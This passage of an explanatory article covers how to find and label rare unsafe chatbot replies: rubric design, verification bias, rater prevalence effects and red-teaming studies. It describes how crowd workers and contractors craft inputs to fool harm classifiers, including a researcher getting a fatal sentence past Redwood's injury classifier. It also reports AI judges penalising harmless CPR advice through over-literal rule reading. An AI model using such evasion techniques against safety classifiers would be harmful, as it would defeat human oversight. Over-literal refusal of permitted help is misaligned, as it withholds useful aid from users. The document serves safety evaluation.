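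HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of the weight on content to include. HealthBench Professional, a later version with 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, adjusts scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). This reduces the advantage of padding but does not penalise a short answer that is wrong.

Educational researchers can test whether a set of questions covers its subject by asking a panel of experts whether each item is essential, a 1975 method described in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026). This identifies criteria that a team could drop, but the panel votes only on criteria that somebody has already written. Rubrics written by language models need particular care because they may leave out important requirements. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) keeps out invented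 criteria by tying each criterion to an exact quotation from the task and fixing the checklist before anyone sees the output, but the checklist can still miss a requirement.

### Whether each part can be judged alone

Some criteria make sense only in light of their purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used AI judges to check chatbots against their developers' published rules, including Sparrow's 23. One OpenAI rule required the chatbot to try to prevent imminent harm, and also to offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life, because they applied the rule's narrow wording without considering its purpose.

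The medicine clause could cause the same mistake. A rater who sees only the question "Does the reply tell the user to stop a medicine?" will answer yes for the reply "Take no more of it and call an ambulance." If that answer alone decides the label, the form repeats the mistake in the clause's first two versions. The question has to include the exception for emergencies, or the form has to ask about the exception separately and the combining rule has to use the answer.

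A question can also be too broad. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training grader had given credit and all three stronger models disagreed. In 36% of them, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some. A criterion such as "names the side effect and says when to get help" should therefore be split into two questions. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied, which splitting the criterion would not fix.

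Rewording the questions until graders agree is not enough. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure in which a language model rewrote criteria on which five AI judges had disagreed. The judges then agreed more often with each other, but no more often with people. Human raters may also ignore the smaller questions, as the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did when they judged replies as a whole despite their rubric.

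### Choosing the combining rule

The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training adds the points for desirable things a reply did and for undesirable things it avoided, then divides by all the points at stake. Suppose the team writes this rubric for the user who has stopped taking tablets:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Tells the user to contact whoever prescribed the tablets | +5 |
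| Asks about the user's symptoms | +3 |
| Acknowledges the user's distress | +2 |
| Approves of stopping the tablets | −10 |

One reply does all four and scores (5 + 3 + 2 + 0)/20, or 50%. A second reply ignores the subject and asks how the user's day is going, so it earns only the 10 points for not approving, which is also 50%. A warm, thorough reply that endorses a dangerous decision therefore gets the same score as an evasive one. If the policy says approval always makes a reply unsafe, the team should apply that rule first and use the points only to rank the replies that pass.

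*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of scoring rule changes results. Its Chinese medical test has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. On the average share of criteria met, 11 leading models scored between 39.6% and 52.1%. Under a stricter rule, an answer earned nothing for meeting fewer than 10 criteria, 1/21 of the marks for meeting 10, and rising credit up to full marks for meeting all 30. The same answers then scored between 17.8% and 32.9%.

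They chose 10 because physicians who answered a sample of the cases met 10.2 criteria on average. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score zero. Physicians evidently leave out some of what other physicians put in a rubric, so a low score does not show that an answer is dangerous. A high score does not show that an answer is safe either, because the criteria all count equally and an answer could meet 25 of them but fail the one about a lethal dose.

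An average over many conversations also hides problems. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their performance dropped by a third in the worst case.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) avoids a fixed formula by having a model follow general instructions to compare two replies, using criteria adapted to the pair. This lets the importance of a criterion depend on the case, but it brings back some of the holistic judgement that rubrics were meant to replace.

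### Splitting a long output

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted raters to judge summaries of novels. The criterion was simple, but the novels averaged over 100,000 words, and having someone read the whole book for each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

Instead, the researchers cut each book into sections and had a language model summarise them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. At each level, raters compared summaries using only the text the model had been given, which might be a few pages of the book or a few earlier summaries. The researchers also gave the model summaries of what came before, for context.

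To test the result, the researchers paid people to read 40 recent books in full. These readers gave more than 15% of the best model's summaries 5 out of 7, and more than 5% of them 6 out of 7. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single step, because mistakes in the early steps carried through to the final summary.

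One such mistake came from *Pride and Prejudice*. The model read a short passage in which a character is asked for her hand and concluded that it was a marriage proposal, but the wider chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. A rater who had read only that passage could easily have approved the summary. The researchers also describe a harder problem, in which love or resentment can build through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form a main theme of the book.

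Harms in long conversations can build in the same way. The user with the suspicious neighbours might receive 40 replies from the invented chatbot. An early reply says that the situation sounds frightening, a later one praises the user for noticing patterns, and another says that friends who disagree may not understand. A rater could reasonably pass each reply on its own, yet by the end the chatbot has helped the user to build a delusion and withdraw from people who might question it. Judging every reply more strictly would not solve this, because even a check that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless replies would flag 33% of harmless 40-reply conversations if its errors were independent.

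A better approach is to have raters or a model collect relevant moments from each part of the conversation, such as every time the chatbot agrees with a claim about the neighbours. A second rater then judges the list alongside the end of the conversation. This works for patterns the team knows to look for, but somebody has to read some conversations from beginning to end to find others. Sparrow's rule model avoided part of the problem by checking the whole conversation, though for only one rule at a time.

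Some harms appear only across many conversations, so reading each conversation in full still misses them. Glaese and colleagues point out that a chatbot could obey a rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, reinforcement learning raised their model's bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias in either direction.

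### Why narrow questions are still useful

Answers to narrow questions show where a judgement went wrong. When two raters disagree about whether a reply is unsafe, their verdicts alone don't show why. If they agree that it mentions a prescribed medicine but differ on whether it "makes stopping attractive", the team knows which words to clarify. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa* that verdicts on single criteria are also easier to obtain than one score that combines everything. Splitting the object being judged also helps locate errors. In the book project, someone who doubted a claim in the final summary could trace it through the earlier summaries to the original page.

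A team can also change how it combines answers to narrow questions without collecting them again. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's criteria to score the AI summaries that Google shows above search results. It then removed the criteria about seeking medical care and recalculated the scores from the existing marks. If each summary had received only a single overall score, the researchers would have had to grade them all again.

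Answers to narrow questions are also easier to check. An expert can review 200 answers to one question and estimate how often raters get it wrong. The team can also give raters other help, such as Sparrow's evidence or critiques written by models. The easiest way to guard against a missing question is to add one about the whole reply: "Apart from the rules above, is anything here harmful?" When a rater answers yes but has marked no rule as broken, either the rater has made a mistake or the policy has a gap, and the team can read the reply to find out which.

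## Finding rare outputs to label

A rater reading the invented chatbot's conversations at random would take about 33 hours to find each unsafe reply. A classifier with the same error rates as the rater described earlier (90% sensitivity, 1% false positives) would flag 10,890 replies a day, 900 of them unsafe. A rater who reads only the flagged replies finds an unsafe one about every 24 minutes, but never sees those the classifier missed. Every quick way of finding examples misses some, so it makes sense to combine several.

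| Source | What it finds | What it misses | Good uses for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | Failures in proportion to how often they occur | Most rare failures, unless the sample is huge | Estimating rates, checking classifiers |
| User reports | Failures that bothered someone | Harm that the user welcomed or didn't notice | Training, spotting new problems |
| Traffic a classifier flags | Failures like those it already recognises | Failures it scores as safe | Training, measuring how many flags are right |
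| Traffic a classifier is unsure about | Borderline cases | Its confident mistakes | Training, finding gaps in the policy |
| Synthetic cases | Failures that someone can describe | Failures nobody thought of | Starting a classifier, testing a known weakness |
| People asked to provoke failures | Failures that a determined user could cause | Failures outside the testers' skills and interests | Training, comparing models under the same pressure |

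A team should record each label's source, because it can't separate the batches once they are mixed. It can pick suspicious conversations more often and still validly estimate the rate of rare outputs, provided it knows each conversation's chance of selection.

### What users report

User reports cost almost nothing to collect, but they give a skewed picture. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, sorted conversations into 20 topics. Some were real conversations that users had flagged for bad behaviour, and the rest came from three projects in which people had tried to provoke failures. Among the 3,165 flagged conversations, 30% were about advice and recommendations and 13% were about images or software. Only 13 (0.4%) were requests for help with malicious acts, compared with 21% in a collection from Anthropic.

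This suggests that users mostly report replies that disappoint them. A user who is told "you were right to stop the tablets" may be grateful, and one who gets working instructions for a weapon has no reason to complain. The provoked conversations had the opposite gap, with almost none about images or software, partly because DeepMind's testers could not upload files.

### What the classifier missed

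The hypothetical classifier missed 100 unsafe conversations, about 1 in 9,900 of the 989,110 it did not flag. If raters check only the flagged conversations, they will find 900 unsafe ones and none of the 100 the classifier missed. They would find the same 900 whether the total number of unsafe conversations was 1,000 or 10,000, so their labels are not enough to tell whether the classifier's sensitivity is 90% or 9%.

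Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose first test was positive. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out patients who never had the definitive test makes the first test look better than it is at detecting disease and worse than it is at identifying healthy people.

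Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of those, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 among those with normal scans (400 × 5/40). The scan's sensitivity is therefore 67/117, or 57%.

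This correction is unstable when the check finds few misses. If 2 of the 40 patients had cancer instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if only 1 did, it would be 87%. The team behind the invented chatbot would have the same trouble. Suppose it knows that exactly 900 flagged conversations are unsafe, and its raters spend 333 hours reading 10,000 random unflagged ones without making any mistakes:

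| Misses found in 10,000 | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 75% or less |

Checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items works better when unsafe replies are common. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the researchers checked 76 replies that an AI judge had labeled safe and 76 it had labeled unsafe. They changed about 11% of the "unsafe" labels to "safe" and disagreed less often with the "safe" labels. In the invented traffic, a sample of 76 unflagged conversations would have less than a 1% chance of including an unsafe one.

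A team can also lower the classifier's threshold so that raters see more of what it would otherwise miss. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *ToxicChat*, when they labelled messages that users had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. They screened the messages with Perspective, a public tool that scores text for toxicity. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages in their test set. They skipped only messages that scored below about 0.04, which cut the labelling by around 60%. In a trial, this screen missed 1 of 48 toxic messages.

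With only 48 toxic messages, though, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. Lin and colleagues also tested other classifiers only on the messages that people had labelled, so no classifier was penalised for missing toxic messages below the cut-off. The researchers expected this to make little difference, but it would matter for a classifier meant to catch what Perspective misses.

The same bias can affect checks on raters. Markov and colleagues audited their raters at OpenAI by choosing, for each category, 10 items that raters had marked undesired and 10 that the classifier scored as more likely than not to be undesired. The second group was meant to show violations that raters had missed, but it could not include any that the classifier had missed too.

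### Choosing what to label next

Markov and colleagues selected training data from real traffic in three ways. They took some items at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Labelling uncertain items to improve a model is a form of active learning. The random items matter because they can include unsafe text that the classifier scores very low, such as 0.02, which the other two methods would miss.

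To test the mixture, the researchers trained one classifier with it and another with random texts only. Each started with 6,000 public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts in the mixture were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random texts. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 37 examples instead of 2. The mixture also produced the better classifier in every category.

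A new project may start without a classifier. In that situation, the OpenAI team had GPT-3 write examples of rare categories from templates that varied details such as the narrator and the type of text. The team used these examples to train its first classifier and its raters. Later, adding a large amount of synthetic text with automatically assigned labels made the classifier worse.

Labelled traffic helped much more. The synthetic insults described earlier had brought the classifier's average score on hateful content to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.843. The score for self-harm, which those synthetic examples did not target, rose from 0.086 to 0.621. Lin and colleagues also found that data collected elsewhere was a poor substitute. A model trained on their own chatbot messages scored 72 out of 100 on a measure that combines catching toxic messages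 with avoiding false alarms, while the best model trained on an older dataset scored 52.

### Asking people to provoke failures

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as Sparrow's raters did. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early effort at Anthropic, in which 324 US crowd workers made 38,961 attempts. The workers chose their own topics. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the researchers comparisons for training a reward model. After each attempt they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and they counted about 35% of attempts as successful.

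Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attempts and often judged success differently from the original worker. With the worker's rating included, kappa was 0.32 on the full five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Among the reviewers alone, the yes-or-no kappa was 0.55.

The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests, because about 50 people made 80% of the attempts. Most workers were paid for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing the same template. The models had learned some programming, but nobody tried to get harmful code from them. In informal testing, Anthropic staff found successful approaches that don't appear in the data.

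The 35% success rate does not apply to ordinary use, but the researchers assigned workers to models at random, so the models can be compared fairly. As measured by an automatic harmlessness score, harmful outputs were harder to elicit from larger models than from smaller ones when the models were trained with RLHF, but not for the other types.

Weidinger and colleagues tried to spread testers' efforts more deliberately. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with up to five parameters: the rule to break, how hard to push the model, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice, and sometimes a demographic group for the model to target. The 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations. The researchers spread attempts evenly across the chosen groups, except for a few from which they could not recruit enough people. Members of the targeted group usually judged the results.

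The method lets a team control where testers look, but it doesn't help the team choose those areas. Gender and racial bias were the most common themes in the conversations, as the instructions intended, and no conversation fell into the image and software topic that users had often flagged. The researchers warn that testers can keep only a few parameters in mind, and that experts may work better with looser instructions.

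More parameters also leave fewer conversations for each combination. A design with 10 rules, 3 levels of pressure, 5 uses and 8 groups has 1,200 combinations, so 8,360 conversations would provide about 7 for each. That is too few to measure how the model handles a particular combination, but each group would still appear in about 1,045 conversations, which is enough to compare the groups overall.

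### Redwood's injury classifier

Red teaming can also supply training data. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested how much this helps with rare failures. Their team at the AI safety group Redwood Research had a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and write the next one. A classifier had to block any new sentence that introduced an injury, and the researchers wanted to get the failure rate as close to zero as possible. They chose injuries because ordinary people can recognise them.

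Contractors labelled each example as injurious, not injurious or "unsure". In training, the researchers counted "unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious. Injuries were scarce, so they used simple rules to find stories likely to contain them, such as searching for the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. This raised the share of injurious examples in the initial training data to 10%, compared with 2.4% in a random sample.

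The researchers also upsampled the injurious examples, repeating them up to five times in the training data. An early experiment suggested that this helped, but the effect was not statistically significant. Upsampling distorts a classifier's scores. If every positive example appears five times, a classifier that learns the altered mixture perfectly will give a score of 50% to a text whose true chance of being positive is 17%. A team that wants to read the scores as probabilities has to correct for this.

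Next, contractors looked for injuries the classifier would miss. They first wrote examples by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce more. In the last round, contractors revised existing examples with software that suggested edits. People labelled the results, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each round. In all, they replaced about 19,000 of the original training examples with new ones.

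| | Before this training | After all three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time to find a failure with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool, but in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler said that it had not improved reliability on ordinary stories at all, and called the results a little disappointing. The original classifier left little room for improvement, since it missed only two injuries among 100,033 examples. It missed so few largely because the researchers had set an extremely strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers still found the stories that got through about as good as unfiltered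 ones, but a chatbot that withheld a quarter of its harmless replies would be useless.

The provoked failures also lacked variety. Ziegler said that contractors reused a handful of strategies. Their instructions were to lower the classifier's score while keeping an injury in the text, so a vague hint of an injury counted as much as a gruesome death. Most of their examples against the final classifier were borderline, but one researcher who used the same software for about an hour got past it with a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies.

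Raters also found the borderline cases hard. Two raters disagreed on 0.39% of the random examples but on 10.2% of the provoked ones. Because of a mix-up with the labelling company, the test sets had no "unsure" option, so raters had to label doubtful cases "yes" or "no". Ziegler later said he would have preferred a narrow definition of failure for testing and a wider one for training. The invented chatbot's team could train the classifier on every reply that hints at stopping medicine, but report clear encouragement separately when testing it.

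### Selecting by disagreement

Ziegler's team also tried having people label examples on which several classifiers disagreed. This made better use of each label, but the gain was too small to include in the paper. Similar methods have since become more common. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes one used at Google. A language model labels a large pool of examples, and experts then label only the confusing cases, which come from clusters where the model's positive and negative labels overlap. The model learns from the experts' labels, and the process repeats. The blogger reports that this cut training data by a factor of up to 10,000 with no loss of performance.

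Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, also generated the examples to be judged. One AI model proposed scenes near the edge of a safety policy, such as puppies on sale in a vending-machine display, and another turned them into images. Three AI raters and the classifier under test then judged each image. The researchers put an image in a "hard" set if the raters split, or if they all disagreed with the classifier. When the raters split, they saw each other's arguments and voted again, and a panel of three stronger models settled any remaining splits.

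The researchers then gave the classifier four labelled examples similar to each image it had to judge:

| What the classifier received | Unsafe images missed |
|---|---:|
| No policy and no examples | 87.5% |
| Policy only | 41.3% |
| Policy and examples from 350 ordinary images | 29.7% |
| Policy and examples from 50 hard images | 24.5% |

The written policy made the biggest difference. The 50 hard images did slightly better than seven times as many ordinary ones, although the margins of error overlap. An earlier model had got all the test images wrong, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. On a separate set of advertisements, whose policy Google had already refined many times, the hard images helped only a little.

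Two trained experts also labelled 100 images chosen because AI raters disagreed on them and 100 chosen without using disagreement. The experts disagreed on 24 of the first group and 17 of the second, a difference that could easily be chance. It is therefore still unclear whether the images AI raters disagree on are also hard for people.

Disagreement can also point to confusing items instead of dangerous ones. Among the replies that most divided AI raters, Oesterling and colleagues found safe replies to unsafe requests, refusals that still gave some help, and hypothetical scenarios. These help improve a policy, but "you were right to stop the tablets" would probably not be among them, because almost every rater would call it unsafe. If the classifier under test also got it right, this method would discard it.

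Mistakes that all the raters share are harder to catch, but adding a different kind of rater helps with some of them. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people labelled each of 27,819 items according to whether an AI system should allow, warn, review or refuse. They disagreed on 4,032, which went to adjudication. Another 932 went to adjudication because a model disagreed with the label both people had chosen. That left 22,855 undisputed items. If 1% of those labels were wrong, there would be about 229 hidden errors, and a random check of 300 undisputed items would be expected to find three of them.

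## Why raters miss rare cases and what reduces the misses

Showing a rater an unsafe reply only helps if the rater recognises it. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This is most likely to cause problems when raters check conversations that a classifier did not flag, since only about 1 in 9,900 of these is unsafe in the invented traffic. If raters find one unsafe conversation among 10,000 but overlook half of the unsafe ones they read, the true number is probably closer to two. The estimate of the classifier's sensitivity then falls from 90% to 82%.

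### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss. A rater may be unable to tell an unsafe reply from a safe one, or may find it suspicious but want more evidence before marking it unsafe. In the standard model, each reply arouses some level of suspicion, and the rater marks it unsafe if that level passes a threshold. Suspicion levels follow one bell curve for safe replies and another, with a higher average, for unsafe ones.

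Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the usual formulas. If H is the rater's sensitivity and F is the false positive rate, then:

- Ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(1%) is about −2.33. A d′ of 0 means the rater is guessing. A positive c means the rater leans towards "safe".

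The imaginary rater from earlier, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, has a d′ of 3.61 and a c of 0.52. The table shows what happens over one day of traffic if this rater's ability stays the same but the threshold rises:

| Threshold | Unsafe conversations caught | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 900 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
| Raised by one standard deviation | 611 | 440 | 829 |
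| Set to make the fewest mistakes | 456 | 100 | 644 |

A rater who maximizes accuracy will therefore miss more than half of the unsafe conversations. Even if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold still misses 31% of them. Raters who need more evidence to flag a reply when unsafe replies are rare aren't necessarily careless, and scoring them on plain accuracy encourages this.

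### Searching for rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people doing a visual search are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate rose from 7% when half of the trials contained a target to 30% when 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 times the typical spread between people, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean some weak results were never published. Most studies used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%.

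People also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. This could matter for long conversations, where a rater who has read 12 harmless replies may skim the other 28.

Trained professionals also miss more cases when those cases are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The setting changed too, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference, but one might have expected radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where they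 believed the mammograms came from current patients.

The evidence closest to the invented chatbot's 0.1% rate comes from a mobile game about airport security. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. These were different items, so the rarest may also have been harder to recognise. But the result suggests that the frequency of each kind of target matters, as well as the overall frequency of targets. If the chatbot's 1,000 unsafe conversations were spread evenly over 12 categories of harm, each category would make up 0.008% of traffic.

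### When rarity makes people less strict

As cases become rarer, people can also start to define them more broadly. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the colour range fell from 50% to 6%. They began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Telling people that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent this, and neither did asking them to be consistent. A bonus for consistency reduced the change but did not eliminate it.

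One of the experiments used text. The researchers wrote short proposals for scientific studies, had 361 people rate how acceptable they were, and then asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 of them. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but describe it as a remedy for itching. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

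This prevalence-induced concept change could hide an improvement in a chatbot. Suppose the team makes its chatbot safer, and it now rarely gives users clear encouragement to stop their medicine. Raters may then start marking vaguer remarks unsafe, so the measured rate of unsafe replies barely changes. The team can check for this by mixing the same borderline replies into the queue every month. If raters mark more of them unsafe each time under an unchanged policy, their standard has shifted.

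Feedback helps determine whether people identify too few or too many cases as the rare kind. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task with 60 people and analysed the results from 51. Each person did the task both with and without being told after every answer whether it was right. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people became less likely to call a given dot blue if they were getting feedback, and more likely if they weren't. With feedback, they even rejected some of the bluest dots.

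Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to correct the imbalance they can see. Without feedback, they notice that they keep answering "no" and suspect they have become too strict. With feedback, they notice that most of their errors are false alarms. For example, suppose someone misjudges 10% of targets and 10% of other items. In 100 trials, they make five misses and five false alarms if 50 items are targets, but one miss and nine false alarms if 10 are.

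People who already know that targets are rare can become strict about what they call a target even without feedback, which may explain the radiologists' misses. People also seem to widen their definition of a target less when the standard is clearer. In the blood-cell study by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, neither novices nor medical workers significantly changed their thresholds when cancerous cells became rarer, unless they received feedback.

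Raters of chatbot replies may miss clear violations of a precise rule if they know violations are rare, and may also apply a vague rule such as "inappropriate advice" more and more widely.

### The blood-cell experiments

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to reduce misses in a working labelling operation. Labellers had to decide whether a picture showed a blast, an abnormal white blood cell that can be a sign of leukaemia.

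They began by reanalysing earlier experiments with students, who had been told what share of each block of pictures showed blasts but got no feedback after the practice rounds. In an experiment with 57 students, those who worked mainly through blocks with 10% blasts missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Taking the majority of seven answers made the miss rate slightly worse, because answers about blasts were more often wrong than right.

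The second study was a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were gold items, which gave users feedback and counted towards the prizes. The rest were the images to be labelled, and 20% of them were blasts. The researchers randomly assigned users to four groups, which differed in whether 20% or 50% of the gold items were blasts and in whether users gave a yes-or-no answer or used a slider to give the probability of a blast. For each image, the researchers averaged nine randomly drawn answers and repeated this 100 times.

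When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled pictures, with either form of answer. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, which made the two error rates much more similar. The unlabelled pictures were the same in both conditions, so changing the gold items alone changed people's judgements.

Asking for probabilities reduced misses once the researchers averaged them. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, averaging nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts, and averaging nine probabilities missed noticeably fewer. Suppose five people put the probability of a blast at 40% and four put it at 70%. As yes-or-no answers, these are four votes out of nine for a blast, so the picture counts as normal. The average probability is 53%, so the picture counts as a blast when the probabilities are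 averaged.

### Recalibrating the answers

Epping and colleagues also corrected the probabilities after collecting them. If p is the original probability and f(p) is the corrected one, their formula is:

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. β moves every answer up or down, and α moves answers away from 50% if it is above 1 or towards 50% if it is between 0 and 1. With α = 2 and β = 2, for example, an answer of 30% becomes 58%, while an answer of 5% becomes 2%. The researchers chose α and β to fit the gold items, whose answers they knew, and then applied the formula to the other pictures.

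The researchers first fitted a separate formula for each user. With 20% blasts among the gold items, individual misses rose to about 58%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. A user who had labelled the minimum of 200 pictures would have seen only about 13 blasts among the gold items, which is little data for fitting a formula. A more basic problem may be that when only a fifth of the cells are blasts, a user who can't tell them apart very well will seldom give an honest probability above 50%. The average of nine such answers will seldom exceed 50% either, even when the nine together are good evidence of a blast.

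The averages showed exactly this problem. Among pictures whose average was between about 29% and 43%, roughly 75% were blasts. The researchers then fitted a second formula to the averages, which moved many of these pictures above 50%. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms still around 3%:

| Labels from nine answers, with 20% blasts among the gold items | Blasts missed |
|---|---:|
| Yes-or-no answers | 28% |
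| Probabilities corrected for each user | About 55% |
| The same probabilities, with the average also corrected | About 9% |

The study did not include a version that corrected only the average, so it does not show whether the correction for each user contributed to the result.

Image classifiers trained on the labels mostly reproduced these differences when tested on new pictures. Those trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. Those trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest when 20% of the gold items were blasts. But every classifier's probabilities were less accurate than those in its training labels, so a team setting a threshold on a classifier's scores has to check the accuracy of those scores separately.

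### Choosing the gold items

The team behind the invented chatbot could copy the more successful mixture by making a third of the queue gold items and half of those unsafe. A rater who reads 200 items a day would then see about 33 unsafe gold items and, on average, one unsafe reply from random traffic every seven or eight days. The difference in unsafe rates between the gold items and the rest of the queue would be much bigger than in the blood-cell study, where the rest of the queue was 20% positive. Raters might learn to recognise the gold items and pay less attention to the rest, so the team should draw the gold items from real conversations, replace them often and include subtle violations. The gold items would also take up a third of the raters' time and expose them to far more upsetting text.

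*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback, placed among longer blocks without feedback, helped people find more rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms.

This can be a good trade, because a second rater can correct a false alarm but nobody rereads a reply that the first rater passed. If the imaginary rater with the original threshold reads 10,000 random conversations, about 109 will need a second look, which takes under four hours, compared with 333 hours for the first reading. Another option is to have two people read every conversation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity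 over having two people screen each case.

Giving raters feedback on a small set of gold items could do harm if unsafe items are as rare in the set as in real traffic, because almost every answer would confirm that "safe" was right. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every trial was associated with larger shifts towards strictness about what counts as a positive. Epping and colleagues therefore recommend giving feedback on gold items that include many positives, to counteract the bias, and using a separate set that matches real traffic to measure how well raters are doing.

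Scoring also affects how many rare cases raters miss. DiagnosUs ranked users who gave yes-or-no answers by their accuracy, so a miss counted the same as a false alarm. If the team believes a miss is nine times as bad, it can deduct nine times as many points for it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people were better at finding rare targets when rewards were unequal than equal. Some researchers have instead falsely told people that they had missed targets. Those people then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. This method also requires lying to raters, who may stop believing the feedback.

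### Answer format, session length and correction

The case for asking raters for probabilities depends on having several ratings of each item, because individual users missed about as many blasts with the slider as with yes-or-no answers. Collecting nine ratings for each of 10,000 conversations would take 3,000 hours, so the team might start with one rating and collect the other eight only for conversations that the first rater puts above a low cut-off, such as 5%. It should also send some of the conversations below the cut-off to more raters, since the first rater may have been confidently wrong.

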